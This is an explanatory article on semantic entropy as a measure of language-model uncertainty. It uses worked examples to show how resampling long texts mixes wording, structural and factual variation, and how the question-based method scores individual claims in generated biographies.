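# Why resampling a language model's sentences mixes wording and structure with factual uncertainty, and how questions separate them

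## How repeated sampling measures uncertainty in short answers

Uncertainty estimation for language models tries to give each output a score that tracks how likely it is to be correct. Such a score is useful because a model writes equally fluent prose whether or not the content is true. One family of methods runs the model several times on the same input and compares the results. Answers are considered more trustworthy the more they agree. These methods need no answer key, and the simplest versions need no access to the model's internals, so they also work on commercial models that outsiders can only prompt. The main difficulty is that only some of the differences between outputs are related to facts.

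### Sampling and spread

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A number called the random seed determines the draws. Resampling means running the model again on the same input with a different seed to get another answer, called a sample. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draws favour the most likely tokens. At temperatures near zero, the model produces almost the same text every time.

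Spread among sampled answers might signal ignorance because, when training has not firmly fixed an answer, the model's probability is spread over candidates that merely sound right. When training has fixed one, nearly all of the probability is on that answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with repeated requests for the capital of France, in which one model returns "Paris" three times and another returns Naples, Rome and Berlin.

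There is evidence that this intuition holds for at least some models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. The two matched closely in base models, which are trained only to predict the next token of existing text, as long as the models answered directly. For example, answers that made up 70% of the samples were right about 70% of the time. The researchers propose that this match results from the training objective. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by moving some of that probability elsewhere, and training would probably make so easy an improvement. Only part of this argument has been proved, and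 the rest is conjecture.

The match often broke down in models given the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and those models were typically overconfident. It also broke down on mathematics problems when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. So for the models most people use, spread can help rank answers by reliability, but it shouldn't be treated as the probability that an answer is right.

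Variation among repeated answers can reveal errors that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Confabulations are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The term "hallucination" also covers errors with other causes, such as false statements in the training data or systematic faults of reasoning.

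### Why entropy over word strings fails

The usual measure of spread is entropy. For a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability p, it is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability. It is largest when every outcome is equally likely, and for ten equally likely outcomes it equals ln 10, or about 2.30.

Counting every distinct string of words as a separate outcome can overstate a language model's uncertainty, because the model can word the same answer in several ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three outcomes, so a model that always names Paris but varies the phrasing would get a high uncertainty score.

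*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with a numerical example. A model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" and the probabilities stay the same, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now gives the right city nine times in ten. Counting the two Paris answers as one outcome with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33.

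### Semantic entropy, step by step

The merged figure is an instance of semantic entropy, which is the entropy of a distribution over meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues later refined it.

In their main tests, Farquhar and colleagues began by sampling ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. They took one more answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, as the model's best attempt and graded that one for correctness.

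The next step is to group the answers by meaning, using entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group when each entails the other. Entailment has to hold in both directions because "Paris is the largest city in France" entails "Paris is a large city in France", but the two mean different things. The test also has to take the question into account, because the word "Paris" is a claim only when it answers a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Another model checks for entailment, either a small one trained for the task or a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt. Kuhn and colleagues checked a small model against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. To reduce the number of comparisons, the algorithm compares each new answer with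 just one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if nothing matches.

The last two steps are arithmetic. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c), and take the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Long answers have low probabilities simply because their probabilities are the product of more token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues so average the log-probability per token, then rescale the group totals to add up to 1. They acknowledge that the averaging has little theoretical justification but say it tends to work.

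The discrete version avoids the issue by ignoring token probabilities and setting p(c) to the fraction of samples in group c. Farquhar and colleagues devised it for models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the full version.

Suppose a model answers the question "When was this composer born?" ten times, and the answers fall into three groups.

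| Meaning | Answers (number of samples) | p(c) | −p(c) ln p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1871 | "1871" (3), "In 1871" (2), "She was born in 1871" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Born in 1874 | "1874" (2), "Born in 1874" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Born in 1869 | "1869" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The discrete semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. The entropy over the six distinct strings is 1.70, so nearly half of the 1.70 comes from differences in phrasing.

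The score's accuracy depends on the grouping. If one of the six answers in the first group read "12 March 1871" instead of "She was born in 1871", a strict two-way test would put it in a fourth group, because the full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date. The score would then rise to 1.17. If the judge instead merged the 1871 and 1874 answers, the score would fall to 0.33. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two biases, in which splitting paraphrases overstates uncertainty and merging distinct meanings understates it.

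Semantic entropy can wrongly separate answers that agree or group answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of a television service where some samples gave the year 1998 and others 1 October 1998, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, describes the opposite case. A model asked what encephalitis inflames gave both "brain" and "central nervous system", and the system treated them as the same answer. Whether two answers match depends partly on what the person asking wants to know, and no entailment model can determine that in general.

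### How well it predicts mistakes

Researchers usually grade an uncertainty score by its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer from the model as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect ranking would achieve 1. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that AUROC does not depend on the scale of the numbers. A score can therefore do well on AUROC even if its values are useless as probabilities.

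The test that made semantic entropy well known used one-sentence answers. Farquhar and colleagues ran each of six models (three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct) on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and school mathematics, with 400 questions per dataset. The models answered without the reference passages that some of the datasets supply, because with the passages they made too few mistakes to study. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

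Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations, against 0.691 for entropy over word strings. Showing the model its own samples and asking whether its main answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687. If anything, 0.790 understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the test covered every kind of mistake, including errors the model repeats in every sample, which the method cannot detect.

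Those models are now several generations old, but the approach still works on newer ones. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on three sets of open-ended questions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.761. Ten other measures of agreement or variation among samples fell between 0.756 and 0.783, so the choice of formula seems to matter little.

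Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. In the reasoning models that Del and colleagues studied, the share of eight samples that agreed gave an AUROC of 0.794 in mathematics, while the model's stated confidence, averaged over eight samples, gave 0.814. Combining the two measures gave 0.842 with only two samples. Needing fewer samples matters because, according to Kossen and colleagues, semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer.

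### Errors that repeat every time

Ten samples that all name the same wrong year have an entropy of zero, just like ten that name the right one. Every score that relies on consistency measures only agreement, so it cannot distinguish an error that the model repeats every time from knowledge.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called such errors self-consistent only if the model's single most likely answer and fifteen further samples were all wrong and all meant the same thing. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors in the test varied between samples, and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The lower figure largely follows from how the errors were selected, because semantic entropy measures how much samples differ in meaning, and these errors were chosen for having samples that did not differ.

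Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, held steady or rose slightly. If that trend continues, resampling will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve.

Newer results mostly agree with earlier ones. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave leading models an official law school admission test five times. The models chose the same option every time on 92% to 97% of the questions, and they repeated their few errors in all five runs. But the test was multiple-choice, and that format can itself create agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffled the answer options on a graduate-level science test and traced a meaningful share of the apparent confidence to the position of the options.

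Models also repeat their errors consistently in free-form answers. In a small audit in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer for four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Sonnet model. The samples often repeated the same misconception in different words. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous sets of answers were wrong. Popular misconceptions are especially hard to detect because a model can learn them from its training text as firmly as it learns facts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Letting a model reason at length before answering may not help, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*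 (2026) found that reasoning made errors more consistent.

A second model can help catch some of the errors that one model repeats, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Within a single model, low semantic entropy shows only that the model is probably not making up a new answer each time. It does not show that the answer is true, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee factuality.

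### One question, one proposition

Semantic entropy also assumes that each answer expresses a single proposition and that answers in different groups contradict each other. The grouping step must decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is a clear yes or no only if each answer makes one claim. In the composer example, all ten samples say when one person was born, so 1871, 1874 and 1869 can't all be right, and the spread across groups reflects disagreement about one fact. The entropy formula doesn't check that groups conflict, so two samples that stated different but compatible facts would raise the score just as a contradiction would. Short answers usually satisfy both assumptions because each sample states one proposition in reply to one question, but longer texts don't.

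## Three kinds of variation in a resampled sentence or passage

These assumptions fail for longer texts as soon as the model can choose what to mention. Farquhar and colleagues found this when they extended semantic entropy from short answers to paragraph-long biographies written by GPT-4. The obvious extension computes semantic entropy over several new versions of each sentence, which the model writes given the text before it. These versions often covered different aspects of the person's life. For example, one might describe family and the next profession.

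Suppose a biography of an invented scientist begins "Marta Lindqvist was born in 1871." One resample continues with "Her father built ships", and another with "She worked as a botanist." Both can be true, and the model may state each fact consistently whenever it mentions it. But neither sentence entails the other, so semantic entropy puts them in separate groups and the score rises. The grouping is correct because the sentences differ in meaning, even though they don't contradict each other.

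Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the problem with short answers, where a model that was sure of a fact could look unsure because it varied its wording. Here the model looks unsure because it varies the order of its facts. Grouping by meaning can correct for differences in wording but not in subject.

### Which fact, which words, which value

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that a model can have as it generates text. Partway through a sentence about someone's education, for example, it may be uncertain whether to give the year of graduation or the field of study next. The researchers call this claim type or order uncertainty. It produces structural variation, meaning differences in which facts a text mentions and in what order.

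Once the model is writing about the person's field of study, "art" and "painting" may both be likely words for the same subject. This uncertainty about surface form produces wording variation. The model may also be uncertain which subject the person studied, so that "painting", "acting" and "sculpture" are all likely continuations. This is factual uncertainty, in which the model spreads probability over different values for one fixed fact.

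Fadeeva and colleagues argue that only factual uncertainty matters for fact-checking. Reordering facts, leaving some out or using a synonym doesn't make a text less accurate, but a model whose probability is split among three fields of study has a good chance of writing the wrong one. They point out that semantic entropy excludes only variation in wording, and they designed their own score, claim-conditioned probability, to exclude structural variation as well.

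Whether structural variation is irrelevant depends on what the score is for. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) write in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that uncertainty about the type of information might be irrelevant if the information is correct and truth is all that matters. But someone who asks for a summary of a drug's risks also cares whether the worst one is missing. If some samples omit a claim, that may also be a clue that the claim is doubtful.

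The line between wording and value isn't always sharp either. Fadeeva and colleagues treat a more general term, such as "art" for "painting", as another wording of the same claim, but a strict two-way entailment test would put "She studied art" and "She studied painting" in different groups.

### Splitting the entropy of a sentence

The chain rule, a standard identity in information theory, shows how much each kind of variation adds to the spread among resampled sentences. The sums are easier in bits, which use base-2 logarithms in the entropy formula instead of natural logarithms. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 and sixteen have 4. One bit is about 0.69 in natural-logarithm units.

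Let S be the resampled sentence, T the aspect of the person's life that it covers, and V the value it gives for that aspect. In "She worked as a botanist", T is profession and V is botanist. Assume that anyone who reads the sentence can identify both. The probability of a sentence is then the probability that the model picks that aspect, times the probability of the value given the aspect, times the probability of the exact words given both:

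p(s) = p(t) × p(v given t) × p(s given t and v)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and averaging over all the sentences the model might write turns each part of the sum into an entropy:

H(S) = H(T) + H(V given T) + H(S given T and V)

H(T) measures structural variation and is zero if the model always covers the same aspect. H(V given T) measures factual uncertainty as the average spread of values within each aspect, weighted by how often the model picks that aspect. H(S given T and V) measures wording variation.

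Grouping by meaning removes only the wording term. Sentences with the same aspect and value go into one group, so semantic entropy over resampled sentences is H(T) + H(V given T). Even this requires an accurate judge, because grouping keeps only what the chosen test treats as meaning, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out.

To remove the structural term as well, we have to keep the aspect fixed. If every sample is about profession, H(T) is zero, and grouping by meaning leaves only the variation among professions. One way to fix the aspect is to ask the model "What was her profession?" The answers have the same entropy as the professions in the resampled sentences only if the question doesn't change the probability the model gives each profession.

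### Two models with the same score

Two invented models show what goes wrong when the aspect can vary. Both are writing the next sentence about Lindqvist.

Model A is equally likely to mention her family, education, profession or home, and it always gives the same value for each. Model B always mentions her profession, but it is equally likely to give botanist, chemist, translator or engineer. Both models have four equally likely phrasings for each value, so each has sixteen equally likely sentences and an entropy over sentences of 4 bits.

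| Quantity, in bits | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Structural variation, H(T) | 2 | 0 |
| Factual uncertainty, H(V given T) | 0 | 2 |
| Wording variation, H(S given T and V) | 2 | 2 |
| Total entropy over sentences, H(S) | 4 | 4 |
| Semantic entropy over sentences | 2 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy of answers to "What was her profession?" | 0 | 2 |

Semantic entropy removes the 2 bits of wording variation and leaves 2 bits for each model. Model A's remaining 2 bits come entirely from choosing which aspect to mention, and model B's come entirely from guessing. The question about her profession distinguishes the models because model A gives the same profession every time, perhaps in different words, while model B gives four professions equally often.

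If Lindqvist had only one profession, model B is wrong at least three times in four. Model A could be right every time, but an entropy of zero doesn't guarantee this, because a model can repeat an error. Semantic entropy over sentences is 2 bits for both models, so it can't rank model A's sentences above model B's. In a test using only sentences from these two models, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

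Semantic entropy can also rank the models in the wrong order. If model A chose among eight aspects instead of four, its semantic entropy would be 3 bits, against 2 for model B. Model A would then look less reliable, even though its facts stay the same across samples and model B's are guesses. A model that has learned more facts about a person has more to choose from, so this kind of spread could grow with knowledge.

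Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose model C writes about Lindqvist's family half the time, always giving the same details, and about her profession the other half, guessing evenly among the four. With four phrasings for each value, its total entropy is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits, and its semantic entropy over sentences is again 2 bits. Its factual uncertainty, H(V given T), is 1 bit, the average of 0 bits for family and 2 bits for profession. Even a perfect measurement of that average would not show which fact was in doubt. Asking about each fact separately would show this, because the answers about family would have an entropy of 0 bits and the answers about profession 2 bits.

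### Sentences with several facts

The split is this clean only because each invented sentence covers one aspect. To derive their score, Fadeeva and colleagues similarly assume, at the level of single words, that each meaning belongs to only one type of claim. But Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that a sentence typically contains several claims (single factual statements). For example, "After training as a botanist in Leipzig, she married in 1895" gives a field of study, a place and the year of a marriage.

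The chain rule still holds if T is the set of aspects in a sentence and V is the list of their values. But H(V given T) then combines the uncertainty about several facts, and structural variation can be larger. Four aspects can form fifteen combinations of one or more. If all fifteen were equally likely, H(T) would be 3.9 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely single aspects.

It may also be unclear which aspect a sentence covers. "She taught botany in Leipzig" could answer a question about her profession, her subject or her home. What counts as the aspect and what counts as its value depends on what the reader wants to know, so the boundary between structural variation and factual uncertainty is partly a choice.

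### Whole passages

Resampling a whole passage multiplies these choices. Suppose a model can state 20 facts about a person, all of them correct, and includes 10 at random each time it writes a biography. There are 184,756 ways to pick 10 facts from 20, so the chance that two biographies contain the same set is 1 in 184,756. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair matches is still only about 1 in 4,100.

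Two passages with different sets of facts don't entail each other, so the ten biographies would almost always form ten groups of one. The discrete version of semantic entropy would then be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the highest value possible with ten samples. A model that made up ten new facts every time would get the same score. A model that always gave the same ten facts, but chose at random between two years of death, would score at most 1 bit and so look much more reliable than the model that knew all 20 facts.

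Grouping passages by meaning is difficult because they select different facts, not because they order them differently. Ten facts can appear in 3,628,800 orders, but two passages that state the same ten facts entail each other whatever the order, so an accurate judge would group them together.

Choosing every fact at random exaggerates the problem, because most biographies of a person mention a few central facts, such as the main occupation. But the effect is nearly as large when most of the facts are fixed. If the model always included the same eight central facts and picked only two more at random from the other twelve, there would be 66 possible sets. Ten samples would still form more than nine groups on average, even though any two would share at least eight of their ten facts.

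Liu (2025) used the same kind of construction to make test texts for *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*. Each text described the hobbies of an invented man called John. Liu picked a fixed number of hobbies from a longer list, shuffled them and put them in a sentence. Two texts had the same meaning if they named the same hobbies. Because Liu knew which texts matched, Liu could check how well six language models judged equivalence.

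Some of the judge models did badly, even with plain lists. Ministral-3B wrongly matched 77% of the pairs that differed, and a Llama 3.2 model recognised only 17% of those that matched. GPT-3.5-turbo did better, recognising 87% of the matching pairs and wrongly matching 7% of the others. These models are small or old, and newer judges may well do better.

Liu's method reduces the effect of such mistakes by using all the pairwise verdicts together to group the texts. With the four better judges, the average error in its entropy estimates was at most 0.08 in every setting. But these estimates measure how much the lists of hobbies vary, and none of John's hobbies is in doubt. Liu presents the result as a measure of variability in meaning, which is fair. It would be misleading as a measure of factual uncertainty, even with a better judge.

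Results on real passages are consistent with this. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Tell me about Einstein", for which one sample may be organised around his academic work, another around his early career and a third around his personal life. Luo, Qiu and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers on many topics, with five samples per prompt. For responses from Llama3-70B, the correlation between semantic entropy and an automatic factuality score was −0.067, which is close to zero. A useful uncertainty score should have a strongly negative correlation with factuality.

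Structural variation would explain such a weak result, but it may not be the only cause. Every method in the comparison did worse on LongFact than on biographies, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the range of topics and more complex reasoning. Their own method, which gives less weight to minor themes in a response, reached a rank correlation of −0.229 with the same model. That is still weak, although a rank correlation is not directly comparable with the earlier figure.

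### Partial agreement

Samples from a well-informed model usually agree in part. For example, two random selections of 10 facts from 20 share five on average. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence of meaning is harder to apply to passages that express many propositions and may agree only partially. Two-way entailment classifies two texts only as the same or different in meaning, and "different" covers pairs that are related in quite distinct ways. The table compares three texts with "She was born in 1871 and worked as a botanist."

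| Text | Relation to the original | Two-way entailment | Any conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She worked as a botanist." | The original entails it, but it does not entail the original | Different | No |
| "She worked as a botanist and had two sisters." | They share one fact, and each adds another | Different | No |
| "She was born in 1874 and worked as a botanist." | They share one fact and contradict each other on another | Different | Yes |

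Only the text with the year 1874 is evidence of factual uncertainty. Entailment models can in principle pick it out, because they usually label text as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). Two-way entailment treats "neutral" and "contradiction" alike, which loses this distinction. Neutral labels are likely to be common in long texts, since Luo and colleagues observe that irrelevant sentences tend to receive them.

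Grouping texts together unless they contradict each other doesn't produce consistent groups, although it would handle all three examples in the table correctly. Sorting texts into separate groups requires that if one text matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. Liu proves that mutual implication has this property, but absence of contradiction lacks it. "She worked as a botanist" is compatible with both "She was born in 1871" and "She was born in 1874", but the two birth years contradict each other, so no set of separate groups can keep every compatible pair together and every contradictory pair apart.

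In their biography experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used a compromise for short answers, in which two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1871" and "12 March 1871" would match, which is usually what a reader wants. But two answers can still match a third without matching each other, as "1871" and "1874" both match "in the 1870s". If the algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each group, the entropy depends on the order in which the answers arrive. It is zero if "in the 1870s" comes first, because all three answers join one group, but 0.92 bits if "1871" comes first, because "1874" then starts a second group.

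Such cases should be fairly rare when the answers are single names, dates or places. The compromise helps little for passages, because if two passages each contain a fact missing from the other, neither entails the other and they would still end up in separate groups.

Any grouping rule also has to put each text in exactly one group. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this as a limit of cluster-based methods, since a response may belong to several groups. For example, a biography that gives the year 1871 and the profession botanist may match some samples on the year and others on the profession. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a score for how well a new response fits each existing group, but still assigns the response only to the most probable group. Liu concedes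 that the measure tested on hobbies does not account for texts that partly agree.

Even a perfect grouping rule would yield only one number for the whole passage. If nine facts were solid and one was a guess, a reader could not tell from that number which was the guess. Bouchard and colleagues describe several families of methods that instead split a response into sentences or claims, then use further samples to score each one separately. Vashurin and colleagues conclude that sampling methods cannot work on individual claims, because sampled texts may diverge too much and leave some claims out. This is a sound objection to comparing whole samples, but it does not rule out all sampling methods.

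## Turning each claim into questions, step by step

A resampled passage may leave out a claim, so in their method for paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues ask the model about each claim directly. They work out which questions the claim would answer, ask the model each question several times and compute the semantic entropy of the replies. Each question keeps the subject fixed, which should remove structural variation.

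The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, in two calls of three.
3. The model that wrote the paragraph gives three short answers to each question.
4. For each question, an entailment model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning. The entropy over the groups is the question's score.
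5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

A claim with a high score is probably a confabulation. Another model can extract the claims and write the questions, but the model that wrote the paragraph has to answer them, because the score is meant to measure that model's uncertainty.

### Claims and questions

The extraction prompt is an instruction to list every specific factual proposition in the text, each as a separate sentence. The list needs to be complete because a missing claim never gets a score. Farquhar and colleagues checked the lists for their own dataset and agreed with all of them, but those paragraphs were short, averaging 442 characters and about seven claims.

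The model receives the paragraph up to the claim, then the claim itself, and must list three questions that might have led to that sentence, along with their answers. For the claim "Lindqvist worked as a botanist in Leipzig", one question could be "What was Lindqvist's profession?", with the answer "botanist".

The researchers ask for three questions at a time because a list encourages the model to aim each question at a different part of the claim. They noticed that a list sometimes left out an obvious part, so they run the same prompt twice. If the second run repeats a question from the first, the repeat still adds three samples, but it also gives that part of the claim more weight in the average.

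The prompt forbids questions that include specific facts from the claim, because the model could copy those facts into its answers. The answers would then agree even if the model was uncertain about the fact being checked. For example, "Where did the botanist Marta Lindqvist work?" states her profession, so it can test only the city.

It also rules out yes-no questions. The article doesn't explain why, but such questions usually have to state the fact they check, as in "Was Lindqvist a botanist?" They also hide disagreement, because a model that gives chemist, translator and engineer as answers to an open question could answer "no" to this one every time. With only two possible answers, the entropy can't exceed 0.693, half the score for four different answers to an open question.

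Even with these rules, some questions miss their target, and Farquhar and colleagues call this step the main source of errors in the procedure.

### Short answers

For each answer, the model sees the user's original request, the text so far and the new question, with an instruction to reply in as few words as possible, for example with only a name, place or thing. Without that instruction, the version of GPT-4 in the experiment tended to give "long, convoluted and highly hedged answers".

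Short answers also leave no room for extra facts, which would bring back the structural variation that the questions are there to remove.

GPT-4 also often declined to answer, which the researchers did not commonly see with LLaMA 2, Falcon or Mistral. Three replies of "unknown" would form one group and the claim another, giving a score of 0.562. That is low when the model has failed three times to supply a fact it had stated in the paragraph. A question therefore gets the maximum score if more than half of its answers (at least two of three) contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear".

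This rule matches exact phrases, so it would miss a reply of "I don't know". It can also penalise a correct claim. If a biography says that the date of someone's death is unknown and the model answers "unknown" three times, the rule assigns the claim maximum uncertainty even though all three answers agree with it.

### Grouping the answers with the claim

Farquhar and colleagues add the original claim to the three answers as a fourth item. They do this to tie the score to the paragraph's content and to help reveal questions that the model has understood in a completely different way. For example, if the question is "What did Lindqvist do in Leipzig?" and all three answers are "studied", the answers agree but don't mention her work as a botanist. They would score 0 on their own, but they score 0.562 with the claim included.

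Including the claim with the new answers also helps when the model happens to write something it rarely says. A model might give 1874 as a birth year nine times in ten but write 1871 in the biography. Three new answers would probably all be 1874, so the problem would show only if the claim were included.

But entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which item differs from the rest. If two answers support the claim and one differs, the score is 0.562. It is also 0.562 if all three answers agree with each other and contradict the claim, although that is much stronger evidence against the claim. Counting the answers that match the claim would separate the two cases, with two matches in the first and none in the second.

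For the grouping, the researchers used DeBERTa, a fairly small model trained to recognise entailment, because it gave a higher AUROC on their training data than the alternatives. But it missed more true entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they used the looser matching rule, which requires entailment in only one direction and no contradiction.

Suppose an entailment model recognises 80% of true entailments, and its misses in the two directions are independent. Among pairs that mean the same thing, it would confirm both directions for only 64%, so a strict test that requires both would split over a third of them. Accepting entailment in either direction would keep 96% of them together.

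The looser rule also helps because the claim usually contains more than the answer. "Lindqvist worked as a botanist in Leipzig" entails the answer "botanist", but "botanist" entails nothing about Leipzig. A strict test would therefore put the claim in a group of its own even when every answer supported it.

### A worked score

With four items per question, the entropy can take only five values. The table uses natural logarithms.

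| How the four items divide | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 1 | 0 |
| Three and one | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.562 |
| Two and two | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Two, one and one | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.040 |
| Four groups | 0.25 each | 1.386 |

For the claim "Lindqvist worked as a botanist in Leipzig", the six questions might produce these results:

| Question | Three sampled answers | Division, including the claim | Entropy |
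|---|---|---|---|
| What was Lindqvist's profession? | botanist, botanist, botanist | One group | 0 |
| In which city did she work? | Leipzig, Leipzig, Leipzig | One group | 0 |
| What was her field? | botany, botany, chemistry | Three and one | 0.562 |
| In which country did she work? | Germany, Germany, Germany | One group | 0 |
| What did she study in her work? | plants, plants, plants | One group | 0 |
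| What did she do after leaving school? | married, travelled, taught | Four groups | 1.386 |

The claim's score is (0 + 0 + 0.562 + 0 + 0 + 1.386) / 6 = 0.325.

Most of the score comes from the last question, which is too open to test the claim. Lindqvist could have married, travelled and taught, so the answers don't conflict. Without that question the average would be 0.112, so including it almost triples the score.

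The score also depends on the entailment rule. None of the answers entails the whole claim, so a strict two-way test would separate the claim from the answers in every row. That would raise the score from 0.325 to 0.779 for the same answers.

Averaging can also make a claim with one invented detail look only moderately doubtful. Suppose a model always gives the correct profession but a different invented city each time, and three of the six questions concern each fact. The profession questions score 0 and the city questions 1.386, so the claim scores 0.693, the same as if the answers to all six questions had split evenly between two meanings. This is a reason to split claims into smaller ones.

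Three new answers are also too few to measure the spread accurately. Model B chose evenly among four professions, so its true entropy is ln 4, or 1.386. A question gets that score only if the claim and the three answers name four different professions, which happens less than 10% of the time. The expected score is about 0.92. Such underestimates matter less for ranking claims than for reading the score as an exact amount of uncertainty. Averaging over six questions reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove the underestimate.

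### What it costs

Each claim takes 20 model calls, two to write six questions and 18 to answer each question three times. A paragraph with seven claims takes 141 calls, including one to extract the claims.

If the entailment model compares each new item with one member of each existing group, as in the method for short answers, it also needs three to six comparisons per question, or 18 to 36 per claim, each in two directions. DeBERTa is small enough that these comparisons are a minor part of the total computation.

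The answers are only a few words long, so generating them takes little compute. But each call also has to process the text so far, and longer documents contain more claims. Doubling a document's length therefore roughly doubles the number of calls and makes the average call longer.

Han, Band and colleagues write in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that detection with many samples becomes computationally infeasible as models and their outputs grow. Two of them, Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal, also worked on the question-based procedure. "Infeasible" seems too strong for a single paragraph, where the extra text is the questions plus a few hundred words of answers. It is more plausible for a service that would have to check every long response it produced.

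### The test on biographies

To test the procedure, Farquhar and colleagues created a dataset called FactualBio. They randomly chose 21 people from WikiBio, a collection of biographies, and had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write a paragraph about each. All 21 were notable enough for a Wikipedia page, but none had extensive coverage online. They suit the test because a model is likely to get some facts about such people right and make up the rest.

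The researchers labelled the 150 claims in the paragraphs by hand as true or false, and 45 of them (30%) were false. As in the tests on short answers, they counted every false claim as an error to detect, including any that the model would repeat each time.

They compared the procedure with two other ways of using GPT-4 to check its own claims. In the simpler one, which they call self-check, they give the model the text so far and the claim, and ask whether the claim is likely to be true. This takes only one call per claim.

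The other is a version of P(True), which uses the probability a model assigns to its answer being true. The researchers give the model a generated question, the new answers to it under the label "brainstormed ideas", and the original answer, then ask whether the original answer is true. They had no access to GPT-4's token probabilities, so they ran this prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" replies instead.

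The main text reports that semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either alternative, but it doesn't give the values.

The researchers also measured how accurate the remaining claims were after they rejected the most doubtful ones. With no rejections, 105 of the 150 claims are correct, or 70%. If they used a perfect score to reject the worst 20%, all 30 rejected claims would be false, and 87.5% of the other 120 would be correct. Averaging the accuracy over all possible cut-offs gives the area under the rejection accuracy curve, or AURAC. Semantic entropy was substantially better on this measure too.

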